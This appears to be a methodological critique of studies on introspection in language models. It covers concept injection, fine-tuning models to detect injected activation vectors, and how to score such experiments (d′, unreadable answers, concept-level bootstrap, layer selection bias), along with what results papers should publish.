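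Here α is the accepted error probability and SE is the standard error. His estimate is 0.07 percentage points above chance, and his published margins imply an SE of about 0.021 points. With α at 0.0001, z is 3.72 and the margin is 0.07 + 3.72 × 0.021, or about 0.15 points. An AUROC 0.15 points above chance would mean three more yes answers per 1,000 intervention trials than per 1,000 control trials, too few to be useful for monitoring.

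A tight bound on yes-or-no answers does not always tightly bound sensitivity. An observer with a d′ of 1 that says yes only when the evidence is at least four standard deviations above the control mean would also have an AUROC of 0.5007, because it would almost never say yes. Ferrara's two models were less extreme. The published scores imply that Qwen said yes on 2% to 3% of these trials and Mistral on about 95%, so a d′ of 1 would have separated the hit and false-alarm rates by about 14 points for Qwen and 5 for Mistral.

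Pooling data across models can also make d′ too low. The pooled d′ of 0.0039 is lower than the value for either model, 0.017 for Qwen and 0.022 for Mistral. Suppose two models both have a d′ of 1, but one has a false-alarm rate of 2% and the other 90%. Averaging their hit rates and their false-alarm rates before calculating d′ gives only 0.27. Experimenters should calculate d′ for each model separately and then combine the results. The pooling method makes no practical difference here because both models' values are tiny.

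The sample also has to be large enough for the margin. In Ferrara's simulations, the 95% interval for d′ was 1.24 wide with 32 benchmark items and 0.46 wide with 256. With only 32 items, a model with a useful level of detection could therefore still produce a null result.

### Whether the experiment could have found an effect

A model could score at chance because the grading software misreads its answers. To check this, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions, using 400 random directions, and tested it on 100 new ones. It answered all 100 intervention trials and all 100 control trials correctly. The reported d′ of 5.15 is the highest value that the 1/(2N) rule allows with 100 trials of each kind, so the true value is uncertain.

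The trained model's success makes the null result informative, because it shows that the procedure can register correct reports and that a model of this size can learn to give them. It doesn't show that the procedure would detect a faint effect, because each intervention in this test replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, and the model had trained on the same kind of change.

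The probes are better evidence that the original models had information to report. A linear probe on layer 16, where the intervention took place, correctly classified 95.8% of held-out activations for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. Probes on later layers made no errors on 48 held-out examples. Information about the intervention therefore persisted close to the output, but the models' yes-or-no answers didn't reflect it. As with the logit lens, an experimenter can extract this information, but the model may be unable to use it in a report without further training.

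One of the controls makes the null result less general than it seems. Ferrara disturbed the activations in a random direction to check whether models were reacting to disturbance in general. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38.0% of these trials, compared with 6.7% of targeted interventions and 4.5% of control trials. The question was whether the computation had changed, and on the random-direction trials it had, so these reports were correct. If we count these trials as interventions, GLM's d′ on them is about 1.4.

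Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance, not access to the particular component he altered, and notes that these rates are unpaired. His interpretation is fair, but noticing a disturbance still counts as detection. The random vector might also have pushed GLM towards answering "yes" to any question. Asking it a factual question under the same disturbance would test this. Without that test, the null result applies to the targeted interventions, not to every alteration of the activations.

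Ferrara's null result also doesn't contradict the positive results from concept injection. The models had at most 15 billion parameters, and the eight-model comparison used only layer 16. Most of the targeted interventions, such as scaling activations or setting them to zero, involved no nameable concept, so Ferrara couldn't score whether a model identified what had changed. A 7B model may fail to detect a scaled activation while Gemma3-27B detects the injected concept of garlic.

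### Unreadable answers

Ferrara required each answer in a fixed machine-readable format, usually within 128 tokens. Some models reached the token limit while still reasoning, and others did not follow the format. He excluded a ninth model, Qwen3-14B, because only 5 of its 384 answers were readable.

Missing answers would only reduce the sample size if they were equally common in both conditions. In the three-model set, however, 14.4% of answers were unreadable on intervention trials and 11.1% on control trials, probably because the intervention damaged some of the text. An invented model shows how this affects the score. It says yes in 95% of its readable answers whether or not there was an intervention:

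| | Yes | No | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 intervention trials | 703 | 37 | 260 |
| 1,000 control trials | 760 | 40 | 200 |

| Treatment of unreadable answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Count them as no | 70.3% | 76.0% | −0.17 |
| Count them as yes | 96.3% | 96.0% | 0.04 |

Giving an unreadable answer no credit as evidence of a change has the same effect as recording it as a "no". For a model that usually says yes, this removes more hits than false alarms.

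In Ferrara's two-model set, dropping unreadable answers gives a d′ of 0.0039 (95% interval 0.0017 to 0.0062), and counting them as no evidence gives −0.122 (−0.134 to −0.109). Both results are statistically significant, but in opposite directions. At these models' yes rates, a d′ of −0.122 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.48, about 2 points below chance. The 0.15-point bound therefore accounts for random error among readable pairs but not for uncertainty from missing answers.

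Ferrara attributes the size of each model's shift in d′ to the gap in unreadable answers between conditions, but the model's usual answer also matters. In the three-model set, Mistral had a gap of 6.7 points and its d′ fell by 0.250. Qwen had a gap of 2.7 points, but its d′ fell by only 0.0004 because it almost always said no, so counting unreadable answers as no changed very little.

The second rule, counting unreadable answers as no evidence, can also make a model appear capable of detection. Qwen2.5-0.5B produced only 10 complete pairs, and its readable answers gave a d′ of 0. Applying the rule raised this to 0.83.

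A paper should therefore give the number of yes, no and unreadable answers for each kind of trial, then report the score both with the unreadable answers dropped and with them counted as no. It should claim detection only if both scores are clearly above chance. If the scores point in different directions, as they do here, the data don't support a claim either way. Even if the scores agree, they aren't conclusive when many answers are unreadable. In the invented example, the difference score could be anywhere from −25.7 to +20.3 points, depending on what the unreadable answers would have been.

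It is better to prevent unscorable answers by allowing more tokens or by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at a fixed position, which gives a score for every trial.

### Scoring only coherent answers

Concept-injection studies face the same choice when a strong vector garbles the text. Suppose 100 injections produce 20 coherent yes answers, 20 coherent no answers and 60 garbled ones. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* leaves out garbled answers, which would make the detection rate 50%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts them as no, which would make it 20%.

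The first rate describes only the injections that left the model able to answer. These may be unusually weak or involve unusual concepts, so the rate could be higher or lower than it would be if every answer were coherent. The second rate combines failure to detect the injection with failure to write coherently. A reader can convert one rate into the other if the paper also gives the share of coherent answers.

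That share can be very small. Lederman and Mahowald kept injection strengths at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer. At that minimum, a reported detection rate of 50% among coherent answers would mean a coherent yes on 2.5% of all injections. They kept coherent denials that the model has any thoughts or mental states. Dropping those would remove only "no" answers and raise the detection rate.

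### A signal in the confidence ratings

The null result for written answers doesn't extend to everything the models reported. Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no change", but its confidence separated intervention trials from control trials with the AUROC of 0.647 described earlier, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.53 under the equal-variance model.

Qwen's answer never varied, so the score measures only whether its confidence differed between the two kinds of trial. As Ferrara points out, this result isn't about calibration.

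Unlike the detection score, this result barely depends on how unreadable answers are treated. Counting them as no evidence changes the AUROC from 0.647 to 0.653. The result also remains significant after correcting for the eight models examined. The published interval implies a p-value of about 0.00005, which becomes 0.0004 when multiplied by eight. For GLM-4-9B, the other model above chance, the same correction raises the p-value from about 0.008 to 0.07. Both calculations treat the reports as independent, so they may overstate the evidence.

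### Sampling concepts as well as trials

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B detected 38.2% of injections across 500 concepts, with 100 trials per concept. Detection rates varied widely between concepts, with a median of 30%. The model detected 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials, including garlic (100%), chocolate (99%) and trees (97%), and never detected 63 others, including silk, mirrors and irony.

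The 50,000 trials are therefore not 50,000 independent pieces of evidence about how well Gemma detects concepts in general. Another hundred trials with garlic would provide almost no information about a concept that isn't on the list. A confidence interval has to account for the choice of concepts as well as random variation between trials.

Macar and colleagues report 38.2 ± 1.5 points for the difference score. If that were a 95% interval, it would be too narrow to cover the choice of concepts. The 118 concepts at the two extremes are enough to make the standard deviation between concepts at least 22 points, which gives an interval of at least ±1.9. If ±1.5 is instead one standard error based on variation between concepts, the standard deviation is about 33.5 points. Using that value, the 95% intervals for a detection rate of 38.2% would be:

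| Concepts | Trials per concept | Total trials | Treating trials as independent | Allowing for the choice of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±4.3 points | ±9.8 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | ±1.3 points | ±9.3 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.3 points | ±4.3 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | ±1.3 points | ±3.1 points |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | ±0.4 points | ±3.0 points |

With 50 concepts, running ten times as many trials barely narrows the correct confidence interval. Running one trial on each of 500 concepts is more informative than running 100 on each of 50, and takes a tenth as many trials.

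A clustered bootstrap gives the correct interval without a formula. The experimenter draws 500 concepts at random from the 500 tested, allowing repeats, and includes all the trials for each concept drawn. They recalculate the score, repeat the whole process a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The interval already includes the variation between trials, because each concept's observed rate is partly due to chance. Also resampling trials within each concept would count that variation twice, which makes a noticeable difference only when there are few trials per concept.

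To compare two models tested on the same concepts, the experimenter should use the same concepts for both models in each resample. Difficult concepts then lower both scores together, which usually narrows the interval for the difference. Control trials contain no concept, so the experimenter should resample them in groups that share a prompt wording or trial number.

Bootstrapping can't correct for an unrepresentative list of concepts. Macar and colleagues found that the concepts Gemma detected best tended to be concrete and distinctive, so a list of mostly abstract nouns would probably produce a lower average detection rate.

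Models need the same treatment if a paper makes a claim about models in general. *Introspection or entropy* measures how much further injection shifts the answer towards "YES" on the detection question than on factual questions. The average difference over 14 models was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163, but individual models ranged from −2.83 to +4.14. The four most extreme values alone imply an interval of at least ±0.9 for a wider population of models. The average is close to zero because large differences in opposite directions cancel, so it doesn't show that a typical model has no difference between the two shifts.

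### Choosing the best layer and strength

Researchers rarely know in advance where to inject a vector or how strongly, so they try many settings and often report the best. *Introspection or entropy* tests seven layer positions at five strengths each, for a total of 35 settings, and reports peak rates for each model.

Suppose that a model detects nothing and says yes on 10% of trials, with or without an injection. At each setting, the experimenter runs 50 injection trials and 50 control trials. The true difference score is always 0, but the observed one has a standard deviation of

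$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{50} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{50}} = 0.06$$

or 6 points. The highest of 35 independent values from a bell curve is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The best setting would therefore show a difference of 12 or 13 points by luck alone:

| Settings compared | Trials of each kind per setting | Expected best difference by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
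| 35 | 50 | 12 to 13 points |
| 35 | 500 | 4 points |
| 490 (35 settings for each of 14 models) | 50 | 18 points |

In the second row, the best difference would exceed about 18 points in one experiment out of 20, but someone who tested that setting as if it were the only one would consider a difference of 12 points significant.

Real settings are not fully independent. Neighbouring layers may produce similar answers, and every setting can share the same control trials because a control trial has no layer or strength. With shared controls, the expected best difference in the example falls to about 9 points. Experimenters can find the figure for their own design by simulation.

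The usual remedy is to choose the setting on some concepts and test it on others. The experimenter splits the concepts at random, tries all 35 settings on one part, and picks the best. They then fix the layer, strength, prompt and grading rules, and test the other part with new control trials. If the model detects nothing, the expected difference on the held-out concepts is 0, however many settings they tried.

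Testing a chosen setting requires new concepts, not just new trials, because the setting may happen to suit the concepts used to choose it. If the list of concepts is short, the experimenter can divide it into five parts and score each part at a setting chosen using the other four. Every concept then contributes to the final score without influencing the setting at which it is scored.

Filtering settings by their results can inflate the reported scores, much as choosing the best setting does. For Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald tried strengths from 3 to 11 and kept those from 7 to 10. One of their two conditions for keeping a strength was a peak detection rate of at least 25%. The detection rates they report for those strengths are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, although the part due to luck should be small with 821 concepts per setting.

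The same applies to Gemma's 38.2%. Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 and a strength of 4 because this combination gave the highest joint score, and they evaluated the layers on the same 500 concepts. Chance has little effect on an average over so many concepts, but the figure still describes Gemma at its best setting, not a typical one.

They tested their trained vector more strictly. They trained it on 400 concepts and measured the 74.7-point rise in detection on the other 100, so memorisation of the test concepts can't explain the rise. However, they measured it at layer 29, the best of the layers they compared on those same 100 concepts. The choice of layer alone can't account for a gain that large, but an unbiased estimate of its size would require choosing the layer on separate concepts.

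## Checking a published claim step by step

Most claims about introspection in language models are of five kinds, and each needs a different score:

| Claim | Score that would support it | Score often mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model notices a change | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, or d′, with a factual question asked under the same injection | Hit rate alone, or the joint score |
| It knows what changed | Share of injections it names correctly, compared with a shuffled baseline and with a prompt that doesn't mention injections | Detection rate, or forced identification |
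| It knows when its report is right | Type 2 AUROC within each kind of trial, or M-ratio if there are enough errors | Average confidence, or ECE |
| Its percentages can be taken literally | ECE and the direction of the error, at a stated share of injection trials | Type 2 AUROC |
| It has no such ability | An upper limit on the effect, with evidence that the test could have found one | A non-significant difference, or a low hit rate |

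A low hit rate is weak evidence for the last claim because the model may be unwilling to answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey) reports that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better.

### The headline and the counts

In 2025, Joshua Fonseca Rivera reported that he had fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B to detect injected concepts. Its accuracy rose from 0.4% to 85% on held-out concepts, and its false positive rate fell from 6.7% to zero. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) later extended the work to seven models, including DeepSeek-7B.

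Fonseca Rivera injected each vector at layer 20, only at the last token of the prompt, and removed it before the model wrote its answer. In Lindsey's experiment, the vector stayed active while the model answered. The concepts held out of the training set included tornado, volcano, octopus and galaxy.

The first step is to turn the percentages back into counts:

| | Before training | 95% interval | After training, held-out concepts | 95% interval |
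|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections reported | 3 of 240 | 0.3% to 3.6% | 76 of 80 | 88% to 99% |
| Concepts named | 1 of 240 | 0% to 2.3% | 56 of 80 | 59% to 80% |
| False alarms | 4 of 60 | 1.8% to 16% | 0 of 60 | Up to 4.9% |

The model named the right concept on 70% of the held-out trials, not 85%. The 85% is its naming rate at a single injection strength, 40, while the 0.4% it is compared with covers all 240 trials before training. A fairer headline would be a rise from 0.4% to 70%, which is still very large. If the 85% comes from one trial for each of 20 concepts, the model named 17 correctly, and the interval runs from 62% to 97%. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because they treat repeated trials with the same concept as independent.

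### Sensitivity before and after training

Detection after training is clearly real. The log-linear d′ is 3.99, and d′ is still about 2.8 when the hit rate is at the bottom of its interval and the false-alarm rate is at the top of its interval.

Before training, d′ is −0.73, because the model reported an injection less often on injection trials than on control trials. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (Fisher exact test, p = 0.03), but it isn't good evidence about what the model could detect. The untrained model often replied that, as an AI language model, it couldn't detect thoughts. Fonseca Rivera found that example answers in the prompt improved its performance, and he suspects that earlier training had taught it to deny having internal states. The rise in d′ could therefore come partly from the model becoming more willing to answer the question.

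The claim about false positives is much weaker. A fall from 4 to 0 in 60 trials could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The true rate after training could still be almost 5%, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 control trials with varied prompts.

### Could the names be guesses?

A reader can set an upper limit on the shuffled baseline without knowing which names the model gave. Suppose there are 20 concepts, each injected equally often, and the grader accepts any given name for at most one of them. After shuffling, at most one answer in 20 would match on average, so the baseline is at most 5%. The chance-corrected score is then at least (0.70 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 0.68. If the grader accepted each name for three of the concepts, the score would still be at least 0.65.

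Habit therefore can't explain the correct names, but the vector's direct effect on wording might. Rivera and Africa use "I detect an injected thought about", followed by the concept, as one of the answers in training. A model could learn to start this sentence whenever it detects a vector, and the vector's effect on wording could then determine the last word. Giving the trained model the same injections and asking for the first word that comes to mind would show how often this happens.

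### The same model in a larger study

Rivera and Africa tested DeepSeek-7B again with a new training set, and it did much worse:

| | Fonseca Rivera's first test | Rivera and Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Training concepts | A smaller set | 500 |
| Held-out injection trials | 80 | 484, from 121 concepts |
| Injections reported | 95% | 50.0% |
| Concepts named | 70% | 38.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 60 | 0%, from 125 control trials |

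The larger study used strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and test concepts including justice, regex patterns and words in 13 languages. A rate of exactly 50% over four strengths could mean that the model caught nearly every strong injection and missed nearly every weak one, or that it caught half at every strength. Only counts for each strength would show which is true. The log-linear d′ is about 2.65, so the model still detects injections, but 95% is a poor summary of how well this kind of training works on DeepSeek.

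The published error of ±1.0 points for the 50.0% figure comes from five training runs, all tested on the same concepts, so it measures how much the result depends on the random start of training. For new concepts, the 95% interval would be at least ±4.5 points, and up to ±8.9 if the model always detected some concepts and never detected others.

Across all seven models, detection ranged from 43.3% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B, with no false alarms in the main results. Other results in the same paper don't fit these figures:

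- Gemma 2 9B has no false alarms in the main results, but a 5% false-alarm rate in a comparison of token positions, at the same layer and token. Different injection strengths can't explain this, because control trials have no injection.
- Llama 3 8B detects 88% of injections in a comparison of layers, at the same relative depth as in the main results.
- Gemma trained at an early layer "always claims detection", yet its detection rate is 44%. A model that always said yes would have a rate of 100%.

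These may be different training runs or different strengths, but a reader can't tell which without the counts.

The grading also leaves some doubt about the zeros. GPT-4o-mini made the final decision on each answer and had information about whether there had been an injection. Rivera and Africa checked 200 answers by hand and agreed with 97% of the "detected" labels and 99% of the others. That is good agreement on detection, but they don't report a similar check of the concept names, and the judge could have accepted "affection" for "love".

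### What the training taught the models to report

The claim that these models "notice a change" is too broad. In one of every eight training examples, Rivera and Africa injected random noise and trained the models to answer that there was no injection. After training, Gemma denied an injection on 94% of noise trials. But noise does alter the activations, so those denials are misses under the definition of an injection trial used here.

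Gemma also failed to detect most concept vectors that Rivera and Africa had made by a very different method. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated ones:

| How they made the vector | Cosine similarity to the training kind | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
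| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |

Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to detect directions like those in its training set, not anomalies in general. This reading is fair, and it limits what "held-out" means, because the main results tested new words using vectors made by the same method as in training.

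The researchers also looked for the mechanism inside Gemma. The injected vectors start in different directions, and later layers turn them towards a shared one. When the researchers added the predicted final-layer change directly, the probability of reporting a detection was 0.503, almost the same as after an ordinary injection (0.502). Adding the original vector at that layer gave only 0.326. The injection therefore affects the report through a route inside the model, which a behavioural score can't show.

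However, the mechanism also makes a general push towards "yes" more plausible. For the concept "anger", the final-layer change strongly favoured "Yes" and suppressed "No". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found such a push in an untrained 8B model, and training could create a new one. Rivera and Africa mixed ordinary instruction examples into the training set, but these contained no injections, so they gave the model no practice at answering an unrelated question normally while a vector was present. Their experiment lacks a control in which the model answers factual yes-or-no questions under injection.

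### Later training experiments

Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, ran that control on another model, Gemma 3 27B. Like Rivera and Africa, they trained adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. They then asked 24 yes-or-no questions with and without an injection. With smaller adapters, the model was generally more likely to wrongly answer "yes" under injection. The largest adapter, rank 64, showed this problem least, so they used it for their main tests. Rivera and Africa used rank 32, which crashed in Thompson's experiments, so we don't know how strongly injection biases the model toward "yes" at that rank.

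With the rank-64 adapter, the model detected every injection of 50 new nouns and had no false alarms. With a second adapter, also trained on naming, it named 84.6% of the injected concepts. The paper's 92.3% for identification is the average of that rate and the 100% of control trials on which the model correctly reported no concept. The 84.6% is therefore the one to compare with other naming rates.

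The trial counts are also unclear. The description of the test set implies 50 injection trials, but no whole number out of 50 gives 84.6%. The published rates would all fit 500 injection trials and 500 control trials, but with ten prompts, 500 control trials could contain as few as ten different inputs.

This result, from a different model and different code, supports the claim that training can produce accurate detection, but it doesn't replicate the DeepSeek result. Ferrara's fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which made no errors on 200 trials, also supports this limited claim.

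Thompson and colleagues then tested whether the training improved anything else. After training on detection alone, the model named only 2.6% of injected concepts, up from 0% before. Neither kind of training significantly changed how well the model could think about a concept on request while copying a sentence. When asked whether an injected concept was living or nonliving, the detection-trained model answered "living" for all six, including concrete and spears.

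They conclude that these abilities may have little to do with a model of the self. The naming result is good evidence that detection and naming are separate skills. The other two results are weaker evidence, because a non-significant change doesn't rule out a useful one, and the questions about properties used only a few examples.

### Which wording the evidence supports

The 2025 data support the statement that, after training, DeepSeek-7B reported 95% of injections of new concepts and named 70% of them. Anyone repeating it should add that the vectors were of the same kind as in training, and that the larger study found much lower rates. "85% accuracy" is acceptable only if the injection strength is given. "No false positives in 60 control trials" is accurate, but supporting the claim that "the model never claims an injection when there is none" would require several hundred varied control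 trials.

Even perfect detection and naming on this task would not establish that the model has gained a general ability to introspect, because the task covers only one kind of internal state, which training rewarded the model for reporting. Evidence for a general ability would have to come from states it was never trained to report, such as its own uncertainty or a plan it formed without an injection.

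Fonseca Rivera argues that success on unseen concepts means the model learned to read directions in its activations instead of memorising particular vectors. The data support this within one family of vectors. Rivera and Africa suitably limit their claim to introspection about an external intervention, as opposed to ordinary internal features. They also found that detection didn't help the models resist steering. When they steered DeepSeek towards wrong answers to factual questions, it gave the intended wrong answer 45.6% of the time after training, up from 33.0% before.

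Other researchers are similarly cautious about training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method for training models to report behaviours they have learned, but leaves open whether the method produces introspection in the strict sense. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on other information correlated with it. According to the same evidence, training on interventions reduces this problem, which is a point in favour of Fonseca Rivera's approach.

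### What a paper should publish

Another researcher can rescore an experiment if the paper publishes at least the following:

- **Counts:** the number of yes, no and unreadable answers for each condition, concept, strength and training run, with the number of correct names.
- **Prompts:** the full text of every prompt, including those for control trials, with the sampling temperature and the number of different control inputs.
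- **Exclusions:** the rule for leaving out a trial, and how many trials it removed from each condition.
- **Raw answers:** the complete text of each answer, with the logits for "yes" and "no" if available. *Introspection or entropy* traces the effect of an injection on yes-or-no answers to how confident the model already was, and recommends comparing logit differences instead of answer rates.
- **Grader:** its instructions, what it knew about each trial, its decision on each answer, and the human labels used to check it.
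- **Settings tried:** every layer, strength, prompt and adapter size, including those that failed, and which concepts the experimenters used to choose the setting in the headline.
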